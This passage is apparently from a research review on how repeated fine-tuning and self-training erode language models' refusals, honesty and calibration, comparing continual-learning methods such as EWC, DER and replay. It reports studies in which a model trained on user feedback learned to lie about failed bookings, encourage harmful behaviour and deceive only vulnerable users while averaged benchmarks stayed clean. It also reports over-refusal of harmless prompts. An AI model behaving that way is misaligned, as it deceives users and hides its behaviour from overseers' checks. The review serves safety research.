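The revision added a bargaining game with clearer roles and a more encouraging result. Eight agents negotiated a number, such as a noise limit, over six rounds, some assigned to raise it and the others to lower it. An agent broke its role if its proposal failed to move in the assigned direction. Violations increased over the rounds for the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking and for GPT-4.1-mini, and the GPT models' behaviour often changed abruptly around the third round. The Qwen version trained with DPO kept violations low throughout. The effect of training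 in advance can therefore last for at least six rounds in some settings.

### Deception learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) changed the model's weights in every round of their experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the latest model talked to simulated users, who in effect gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without needing matched pairs. The updated model held the next round of conversations.

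The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test situations. There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talks, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse.
- In booking requests, the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error.
- In advice sessions, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
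- In political discussions, users rewarded agreement.

Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political views. Its behaviour generally became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

The model could also learn to deceive selectively. In one set of therapy-style runs, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the harmful behaviour.

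Williams and colleagues tried two protections. Mixing existing safety data into every round had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Fifty safety examples had been enough to protect refusals in Yong and Bach's experiment, but the training in that experiment did not reward harmful answers, whereas the feedback in Williams and colleagues' experiment worked directly against the safety data.

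The other protection used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather. GPT-4o-mini also scored many of the final results, so the evaluation may have missed the same subtle behaviour that the filter missed.

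Scores on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training, so they gave little warning of the harmful behaviour. In the runs with 2% vulnerable users, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy-style conversations much less harmful, so a developer who ran these benchmarks after every round could have concluded that safety was improving.

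The researchers simulated the users and chose situations in which deception would be rewarded, so the results show what a loop can learn from such feedback, not how often real users would provide it. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and others (2024), in which models trained on human feedback became better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. Later work, such as the self-distillation experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, uses the wording of users' replies instead of ratings.

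### Truthfulness, calibration and sycophancy, round by round

Few studies retrain a model repeatedly and report its honesty after each round. The clearest figures come from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), which introduced a method called SPIN. In SPIN, a model learns to prefer answers from a fixed data set to answers it wrote itself, then repeats the process with its new answers. The paper's tests included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

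*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) reports TruthfulQA scores of 33.0, 33.2 and 33.9 over three successive iterations of a SPIN variant. The scores did not decline, but three iterations are few, and the fixed answers from outside the loop may have kept the model stable. TruthfulQA also measures knowledge more than honesty, unlike the MASK benchmark.

Other studies called "self-improvement" revise answers and leave the weights unchanged. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two small models criticise and rewrite their answers to MMLU questions over several rounds. They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

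ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₖ) − confidence(Bₖ)|

Huang and colleagues found that overconfidence tended to grow with more rounds, and by the fifth round, high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start. However, calibration was already very poor. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident in every answer but gets only 60% right has an error of 0.30. The error reached values near 0.7 for Llama-2 and higher for a distilled DeepSeek model. A model guessing at random among four options with complete confidence would score 0.75.

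They also tested a correction that rescales confidence. Their abstract recommends applying it in every round, but in their results it worked better when applied once, after the last round. The results are better evidence than the abstract, and they suggest that further self-revision can undo an earlier correction.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, ran the longest series, with up to 20 cycles on Qwen3-8B. They too appear to have revised the model's answers rather than its weights. The average score on 63 TruthfulQA questions rose from 0.678 to 0.704, equivalent to fewer than two questions, while scores for code and mathematics rose by more than 0.11. Through monitoring, they found no broken constraints in code or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The paper is careless in places, giving the share of tasks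 that settled before the limit as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Still, the contrast between code and truthfulness is plausible, because software can check code far more easily than the truth of a fluent statement.

Some further evidence comes from within a single training run. Kim and colleagues note that in science and tool use, the loss of hedging described earlier came with better performance, so less hedging does not always mean worse calibration. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports instead that expressions of doubt generally became more common as on-policy self-distillation continued. Counting expressions of doubt is therefore a poor substitute for measuring calibration.

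*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured a model's calibration after rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The model needed more correction than one with neutral training, and some of its error remained afterwards. The paper tested a single stage of deliberate sycophancy training, so it does not show whether ordinary self-training would have the same effect over several rounds.

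Sycophancy scores can mislead too. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested SmolLM3-3B at regular points during a training run intended to reduce sycophancy. The model's sycophancy score rose from 0.21 to 0.44 and then fell to zero. By then the model was giving the same answer to every question, and its accuracy had dropped to about 50%, which is what a constant answer scores on that test. The rule for choosing a checkpoint was based only on the lowest sycophancy score, so it selected this checkpoint.

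## Six continual-learning methods compared after one fine-tuning step

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tests six continual-learning methods for preserving refusals. It treats safety training as the first task and a new skill as the second and last. The models are small (2 to 7 billion parameters) and did not generate the new training data. The experiment therefore compares the methods over one step of ordinary fine-tuning, not over a self-training loop.

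Most of the runs start from Llama-2-7B without Meta's safety training. Alssum and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a safety data set, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained the model with LoRA for three epochs on 5,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming problems.

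### Three methods that store no safety examples

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after safety training, λ is the overall strength and Fᵢ is the weight's importance. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's log-probabilities on the old task respond to a small change in the weight:

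Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

If λ is 100 and training moves two weights by 0.1 each, a weight with importance 0.5 adds 50 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.25 to the training error, while one with importance 0.001 adds only 0.0005. Training can therefore move the second weight for a tiny gain in the new skill, but will move the first that far only for a large gain.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) constrains what the model computes instead of its weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, recorded an image classifier's old-task predictions on the new images, then trained it to keep giving those predictions while it learned the new labels. Alssum and colleagues match the last hidden state h, the vector from which a language model computes its logits:

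L = L_new + β E[‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²]

Every input x comes from the new data, so fine-tuning on mathematics compares the new and old models only on mathematics problems, never on harmful requests. Li and Hoiem warned that new images may be a poor sample of the old task, although the method still worked well in their experiments.

MagMax, from Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024), in *MagMax*, acts after training is over. It calculates how far each weight has moved from the base model θ₀, once after safety training and again after the new task:

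τ_safe = θ_safe − θ₀ and τ_new = θ_new − θ₀

MagMax compares each weight's change from its base value after safety training with its change after the later mathematics training. It keeps the change with the larger absolute value, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to θ₀. Linear averaging would use the mean of the two changes instead. If safety training raised a weight by 0.4 and mathematics training then brought it back to 0.1 above its base value, MagMax keeps the 0.4 change. If mathematics training pushed the weight to 0.5 below its base value, MagMax keeps that change and discards the one from safety training.

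Marczak and colleagues chose this rule because the largest changes seem to account for most of what a model learns. On one image data set, keeping only the largest 20% of changes gave similar accuracy to keeping them all. But *Tunable MAGMAX* (2026) points out that the rule does not weight tasks by importance, so a developer cannot use it to favour refusals over mathematics.

### Three methods that store safety examples

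The other three methods use a small memory of harmful requests and their refusals. By default, Alssum and colleagues stored one safety example for every 20 new training examples, which is 250 for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code.

A-GEM, from Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, uses the memory to correct the direction of each training step. It computes one gradient g on the new data and another, g_safe, on stored refusals. A negative dot product means that the planned step would make the refusals worse, and A-GEM then removes the conflicting part:

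g′ = g − [(g · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

With g = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0), so training changes only the first weight. The correction is exact only for very small steps and only for the batch of refusals used to compute g_safe. Alssum and colleagues therefore overstate it when they describe it as formally ensuring that the error on stored examples does not rise. Chaudhry and colleagues write more cautiously that the method "tries to ensure" this.

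Dark Experience Replay (DER) comes from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*. Its memory holds the old model's logits z as well as the examples, and training penalises any departure from them:

L = L_new + λ E[‖f_θ(x) − z‖²]

where f_θ(x) stands for the current model's logits. Ordinary replay shows the model only which token comes next in a refusal. The logits also record how the safe model scored every alternative, so each stored example contains much more information. In the original method, the stored logits came from many points along the training run. Alssum and colleagues take them all from the safety-trained model.

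Refresh Learning, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, splits each update into two parts. An "unlearning" step first moves the weights in the direction that increases the error:

θ′ = θ + γF⁻¹∇L(θ) + noise

Dividing by the importance F means that weights that matter for the old task move less. The "relearning" step then measures the gradient at the disturbed point θ′ and applies it to the original weights:

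θ_next = θ − η∇L(θ′)

Wang and colleagues show that this approximately favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference to the error. They designed it to be added to other methods, and Alssum and colleagues combine it with replay of stored refusals.

### Results with harmless data

The table shows Llama-2-7B's attack success rate (ASR) after training on each task and its score on that task. The ASR is averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3 classified the answers. The coding score is the share of problems solved in HumanEval, a standard programming test.

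| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: solved | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: correct | Code: ASR | Code: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
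| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Every method reduced the damage, and the three with stored refusals nearly eliminated it, partly because they can use examples of the behaviour they are meant to protect. LwF's result is more surprising because it kept the ASR below 5% without using any refusals. Perhaps holding the model's internal state steady on mathematics problems prevents most changes elsewhere too. That would also explain why LwF had the lowest mathematics score.

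The differences in mathematics are mostly small. DER solved 14 fewer of the 500 test problems than plain fine-tuning did, which could be chance. Refresh Learning's drop in accuracy on sentiment, 81 more errors on 1,000 sentences, is too large to be chance. Alssum and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs, so the order of the top three methods on safety means little.

The unlearning step's contribution to Refresh Learning's safety score is also unclear, because this comparison has no run with plain replay. In Wang and colleagues' image experiments, plain replay raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 57.7%, and adding the unlearning step raised it to 61.9%. Replay probably accounts for most of Refresh Learning's effect on refusals as well.

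Plain fine-tuning on mathematics reached 66.0% in this comparison, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has Meta's full safety training, reached only 3.3% after mathematics training in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different judges and settings, but the gap suggests that 10,000 supervised examples produce much more fragile refusals than a commercial developer's safety training. The methods may rank differently on a model whose refusals are harder to remove.

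### Why EWC protected so little

EWC left the ASR on mathematics at 44.8% and cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Alssum and colleagues attribute the coding loss to EWC, which is known to struggle to balance old and new skills. They do not state the penalty strength they used or how they calculated parameter importance, so any more specific explanation is a hypothesis.

The penalty strength, λ, may have been wrong. Van de Ven compared five ways of computing parameter importance and found that the best λ could differ by orders of magnitude between them (*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, 2025). Marczak and colleagues used a λ of 1,000,000 for EWC in their image experiments, 10,000 times the value in the example above. A value copied from other work could easily be far too weak. But a weak penalty would not explain the coding result, where EWC seems to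 have restricted learning too much.

Another possibility is that EWC underestimates the importance of the firmest refusals. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that when a model is confident and correct, its gradients almost vanish, and so do the importance scores. If a model is choosing between refusing and complying, and refusing is correct, the importance is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.6 but 0.0001 at p = 0.99, so the more reliable refusal gets 1,600 times less protection.

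That calculation uses the common shortcut of taking gradients only for the correct answer. The exact Fisher information averages over both answers and gives p(1 − p), or 0.24 and 0.0099, which differ by a factor of only 24. In van de Ven's harder image test, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.3% with the shortcut, compared with 69.5% without EWC, so the shortcut kept most of the benefit. Liu and Chang's remedy is to reverse the sign of the logits when computing importance. They tested it on image classification and on models that answer questions about images, but not on refusals.

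A third possible explanation for both of EWC's failures is that it scores each weight separately, although a refusal may depend on many weights acting together. Suppose a refusal depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights, each with importance 1, and training raises each weight by 0.001. The sum changes by 1, so an accurate penalty would be proportional to 1² = 1. EWC instead adds up the squared individual changes, which gives 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001. If half of the weights rose by 0.001 and half fell by 0.001, the refusal would not change, but EWC's penalty would be the same. EWC could therefore be too weak to protect refusals and still block harmless changes required for the new skill.

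*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports this idea, finding that the loss of refusals depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model along a few sensitive directions, each a combination of weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2016 when they added random noise to a game-playing agent's weights. They restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to their importance scores, but the agent's game score still fell. They concluded that their method underestimated how much some weights mattered.

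Buzzega and colleagues suggest instead that importance scores become unreliable as later training moves the weights away from the values at which the scores were calculated. This drift matters more over many tasks than over one. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that EWC even made Llama-3.1 less safe over a sequence of tasks.

### Harmful answers in the new data

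A self-training loop that learns from users, or whose filter misses some bad answers, may train on harmful text. Alssum and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing part of the new data with harmful requests and answers. Replacing 10% meant that 500 of the 5,000 mathematics examples were harmful. They compared DER, A-GEM and LwF with three existing safety methods, including Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the new data. The table shows the ASR after training on mathematics.

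| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | – |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |

A-GEM lost much of its protection at 10%. Alssum and colleagues point out that methods like it struggle when two tasks conflict, and here the new data directly contradict the stored refusals. DER held up much better. At 30%, its ASR was still below 5%, even though it had 1,500 harmful answers in its training data and only 250 stored refusals.

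LwF appears unaffected by 10% harmful data but collapses at 20%. Alssum and colleagues suggest that distillation fails when the student's data differ too much from what the teacher learned. However, the 10% figures look doubtful because LwF's ASR is identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), as are its mathematics and sentiment scores. Separate runs on different data would rarely agree so closely, so one set of results may be a copying error. If so, the collapse could begin below 20%.

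SafeInstr, an existing method, mixes ordinary safety examples into the new data, so comparing it with DER helps show whether DER's stored logits add anything. With 10% harmful data, SafeInstr's ASR was 5.8% on mathematics, 6.4% on sentiment and 7.2% on code, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER. The logits seem to help on mathematics and code, though adding safety examples alone achieved most of the reduction in ASR. However, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safety through continued fine-tuning.

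Compared with plain fine-tuning, DER also lowered ASR on two other models trained on mathematics, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B. LwF did worse than DER on both, and on Mistral it cut the share of problems solved from 49.8% to 36.6%. Lisa had the lowest ASR on Gemma, 0.6%, but solved only 21.0% of the problems, compared with 32.6% for DER.

### Over-refusal and the number of stored examples

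DER's low ASR came with considerable over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues tested the models trained with 10% harmful data on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the share of these prompts that each model refused.

| Method | After maths | After sentiment | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| LwF | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
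| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

Plain fine-tuning scores well on over-refusal only because the model hardly refuses anything. LwF seems to offer the best balance, but the ASRs from its runs look doubtful. Alssum and colleagues think that models trained with DER and Lisa refuse more because these methods keep training on safety data. The choice of examples may also matter. The original safety training included 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the researchers describe DER's memory as holding only harmful requests and refusals. Storing some of the harmless requests might reduce over-refusal, although they did not try it.

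The paper also does not report how often the model over-refused before it learned the new task. DER trains the model to imitate its safety-trained version. If that version already refused 14% of these harmless prompts, DER preserved an existing fault rather than creating a new one.

DER needed few stored examples. On mathematics with 10% harmful data, the ASR was 2.3% with 250 examples in memory, 2.4% with 150, and 3.5% with 50. The share of problems solved stayed between 20.4% and 21.8%. Storage is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but Alssum and colleagues did not measure whether a smaller memory also reduces over-refusal.

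### What would change in a second round

After a single fine-tuning step, the safety-trained model is the obvious reference. When fine-tuning is repeated, the developer must decide each round whether to keep that reference or replace it with the latest model. This choice affects the six methods differently.

DER can keep the original logits indefinitely, so its target need not move. LwF would have the same moving target as recursive self-distillation if its teacher were always the previous round's model. A-GEM has a similar weakness. It is designed to keep the error on stored examples no higher than it was at the end of the previous task, so earlier damage would raise the limit. In MagMax, a change from safety training would be kept only if no later round made a larger one, which becomes less likely as the number of rounds grows.

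The ranking of methods can also change with the number of steps. Marczak and colleagues divided the same 100 image classes into 5, 10, 20 or 50 successive tasks. EWC was slightly more accurate than MagMax with five tasks (84.4% to 84.2%) but less accurate with fifty (73.0% to 76.8%). *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests whether replay methods, including DER, keep protecting refusals over several successive tasks.

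## Replay across three successive tasks

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned a model on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, one task after another, and tested its refusals after each. They tried all six possible orders. Each task had 5,000 examples from an existing data set, so this was ordinary sequential fine-tuning, not a self-training loop.

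The two main models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both already instruction-tuned by their developers. For each task, the researchers trained new LoRA matrices for three epochs and merged them into the weights before starting the next task. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 240 plain requests from HarmBench, and over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harder ones from OR-Bench. Automatic judges scored every answer.

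Before any of this training, Mistral fulfilled 52.1% of the harmful requests, while Llama fulfilled only 5.8%. But Llama refused 72.4% of the harder harmless prompts, compared with 13.0% for Mistral.

### Erosion without protection

The table shows the ASR after each task when the researchers did nothing to protect refusals.

| Order of tasks | Mistral: after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Llama: after 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
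|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4% | 72.9% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3% | 66.2% | 74.6% | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
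| Science, code, summaries | 65.4% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Average | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

In every task order, both models ended less safe than they began. Each task appears equally often in each position, so the averages across orders show how the damage changes as tasks accumulate. The first task raised ASR by 12 points for Mistral and 17 for Llama, and the second raised it by about 6.5 for each. The third raised it by 4 points for Llama and lowered it by 2 for Mistral. The losses appear to shrink with each task, whereas the compounding formula assumes a constant loss, but three tasks are too few to show whether ASR would level off.

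Task order made a large difference. Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% and Mistral's from 57.9% to 76.2%, and both models did worst when science came last. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide, because the standard deviation across three random seeds of the first task order was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama.

Part of the order effect comes from measuring ASR as a percentage. Science training raised Llama's ASR by 5 points when it came first, but by 13 and 22 points when it came last. In log-odds, the rises are much closer together, at 0.63 when science came first and 0.56 and 0.91 when it came last. As in the toy calculation for self-distillation, the same shift in log-odds removes more refusals when the model is already closer to even odds of refusing.

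Unlike the other tasks, code had an effect that changed direction: it raised ASR in both models when it came first, but lowered it by 2.5 to 15 points in all four cases when it came last. The models had probably not started refusing again in those cases, since Mistral refused an average of 4.0% of the harder harmless prompts at the end of the six orders, with little variation, compared with 13.0% at the start. Instead, a model just trained on code may answer some harmful requests with useless text, which the judge would count as harmless.

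Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. This is the closest of their experiments to a loop that keeps practising one skill. ASR rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, compared with 7.1 and 24.6 after training on 5,000 code examples in one go with the same number of updates. Splitting the training therefore made no clear difference for Llama but may have increased ASR more for Mistral. Each figure comes from a single run.

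### Why some tasks and orders do more damage

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* gives a reason why science questions might be harmful. It argues that the examples that produce the largest gradients do the most damage, and that many of these come from tasks with very short answers. A chat model would normally write longer answers, so training has to change it more.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from the Dolly data set, chosen in three ways. Its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, 12.7% with random ones and 5.8% with those whose gradients were nearest the median. They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence and kept only the medium-gradient examples in each batch. This lowered the average ASR over the sequence from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5, from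 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1 and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3, without any safety examples. A KL penalty towards the original model barely helped. On Llama-3.1, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gave an ASR slightly below the unprotected model's on one benchmark and slightly above it on another.

Selecting data carefully does not always fully preserve safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that fine-tuning raised one model's attack success rate from 0% to 83.0%. Avoiding examples whose gradients conflict strongly with safety training lowered the rate after fine-tuning to 54.2%.

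It also matters where safety training comes in the order. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on pairs of one safety task and one skill, in both orders. There were three safety tasks, such as recognising toxic statements and answering questions without social bias, and three question-answering skills. Across the nine pairs, the model lost an average of 17.9 points on the safety task when the skill came second, but only 3.8 points on the skill when the safety task came second.

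They relate this to the shape of the training error around the weights that the first task produced. The rise in the first task's error is at most about

½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

where ρ is the sharpest curvature of the error at that point and ‖Δθ‖ is how far the second task moves the weights. Two of the three safety tasks ended at points with much sharper curvature than the skills did, so the same movement could do more damage. These tasks do not measure refusals of dangerous requests. Still, the result suggests doing safety training last, which a repeated loop can only do until the next round begins.

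### Supplied answers or distillation

To protect refusals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests worded to look harmful, paired with helpful answers. All 500 came from WildJailbreak. They chose only harmful requests that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

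They used the stored examples in two ways, which they could switch on and off separately:

L = L_task + β L_answers + α L_logits

L_answers trains the model to reproduce the answers supplied with WildJailbreak, as in ordinary replay. L_logits is the logit term of Dark Experience Replay (DER), with the original model as the teacher for all three tasks. α and β are each 0 or 1.

The table gives the results after the third task, averaged over the first three orders in the previous table.

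| Training | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal (hard) | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal (hard) | Llama: over-refusal (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

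Replay with supplied answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but Mistral then refused about two thirds of the harder harmless prompts. Distillation left both models close to their starting behaviour, so Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests. The two methods differed in the same way on three other sets of harmful requests. The replay runs had about 10% more updates than the unprotected ones, but giving unprotected runs the same batches and updates changed the average attack success rate by at most 3.3 points.

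The difference follows from what each term rewards. The distillation term is zero when training starts, because the model's logits still match the stored ones. It takes effect only after task training has moved the logits, and then it pulls them back. Training on the supplied answers changes the model from the first step. If a model opens its reply to a stored harmful request with a refusal 70% of the time, training on a supplied refusal keeps raising that probability towards 100%, whereas distillation pulls it back towards 70%. Training on refusals also changed how Mistral handled new requests. It already refused every harmful request in the stored set, but training on those refusals stopped it from fulfilling others.

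On Mistral, using both signals gave results between those of the two separate methods, but much closer to supplied answers than to distillation. It also made the order of tasks almost irrelevant. Across all six orders, the combined method's final ASR was between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama. Neither model learned the tasks less well as a result. Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, up from 9.8 before training, so a developer who looked only at task scores would not have noticed the over-refusal.

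A third model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, showed a similar pattern in the one task order where the researchers tested all the methods. Unprotected training raised its ASR from 2.1% to 15.4%. Supplied answers brought it down to 1.2% but raised over-refusal on the harder prompts from 79.0% to 91.6%. Distillation kept ASR at 2.1%, with over-refusal at 82.4%.

### Adding more harmless examples

The 150 harmless requests in the stored set were too few to prevent over-refusal, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried an even split of 250 harmful and 250 harmless examples, using the combined method on Mistral in two of the orders.

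| Order of tasks | Stored examples, harmful and harmless | ASR | Over-refusal (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, summaries, code | 350 and 150 | 8.3% | 58.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 250 and 250 | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, science | 350 and 150 | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 250 and 250 | 7.9% | 50.0% |

The even split helped, but over-refusal remained nearly four times as high as in the original model. One reason may be that the original model already answered all the stored harmless requests. They contained no examples of the mistakes a more cautious model would start to make. A better set might include harmless requests the model began to refuse during training, though the researchers did not test this.

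### Why distillation looked stronger after one step

DER was one of the best methods in Alssum and colleagues' one-step comparison, where it kept ASR below 1% on harmless data. On Mistral, the same kind of distillation left ASR at 46.7%. The two experiments used different teachers. The extra tasks are not the main reason for the higher ASR, since distillation left Mistral slightly safer than it was originally.

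Alssum and colleagues used a teacher that had just been safety-trained on the same data set that supplied the stored refusals. Mistral's teacher was the original Mistral, which fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. The Llama results support this explanation, because distillation from a teacher with an ASR of 5.8% produced a student with an ASR of 4.9%.

Distillation also preserves over-refusal. Llama's high refusal rate on the harder harmless prompts barely changed, which supports the earlier suggestion that DER's over-refusal in the one-step comparison came from its safety-trained teacher.

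Distillation is a good choice for repeated training when the starting model already behaves as its developer wants. Otherwise, the developer has to either correct the model before using it as a teacher or train on supplied answers and accept the drawbacks.

### Safe LoRA

Replay needs stored examples. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, proposed a repair that needs only two published versions of a model, one with and one without its developer's chat training. For each weight matrix that fine-tuning changes, they compute

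V = W_chat − W_base and C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

V records what chat training changed, and ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The method replaces the fine-tuning update ΔW with CΔW if the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold τ. This keeps more of the update along directions that chat training changed a lot. For example, if chat training changed one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.1, C keeps about 89% of an update along the first and 1% along the second.

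When Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat once on the harmless Alpaca data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 86.7% without protection and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. They counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which tends to overstate harm. Alssum and colleagues found much weaker protection when 10% of the training data were harmful, with an ASR of 24.4% after mathematics, 35.5% after code and 72.4% after sentiment labelling.

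Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to the saved updates from their unprotected runs. With τ set to 0.5, Safe LoRA lowered Llama's average ASR after three tasks from 38.3% to 20.3%, but raised over-refusal on the harder prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's ASR rose slightly, from 69.6% without protection to 72.4%.

Raising τ to 1.0, which makes the method replace every update, lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4% in the one task order tested. That is close to the original model's 52.1%, perhaps because the method had undone much of the fine-tuning. The experiment did not include task scores, so we cannot tell whether the model kept its new skills. Each update also came from training the unrepaired model, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer repaired the model after each task before training it on the next.

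### Does keeping the refusal direction keep refusals?

Arditi and others (2024) found that in each of 13 open models, a single direction in the model's internal activity largely controls refusal. If fine-tuning reduces refusals by rotating this direction, a developer could monitor the direction instead of testing the model on harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether refusals decline as the direction rotates.

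They computed the direction r at one layer by subtracting the average activity on 112 harmless prompts from the average on 112 harmful ones. They compared it with the original direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way. They also removed the direction from the model's activity x while it answered 60 other harmful prompts:
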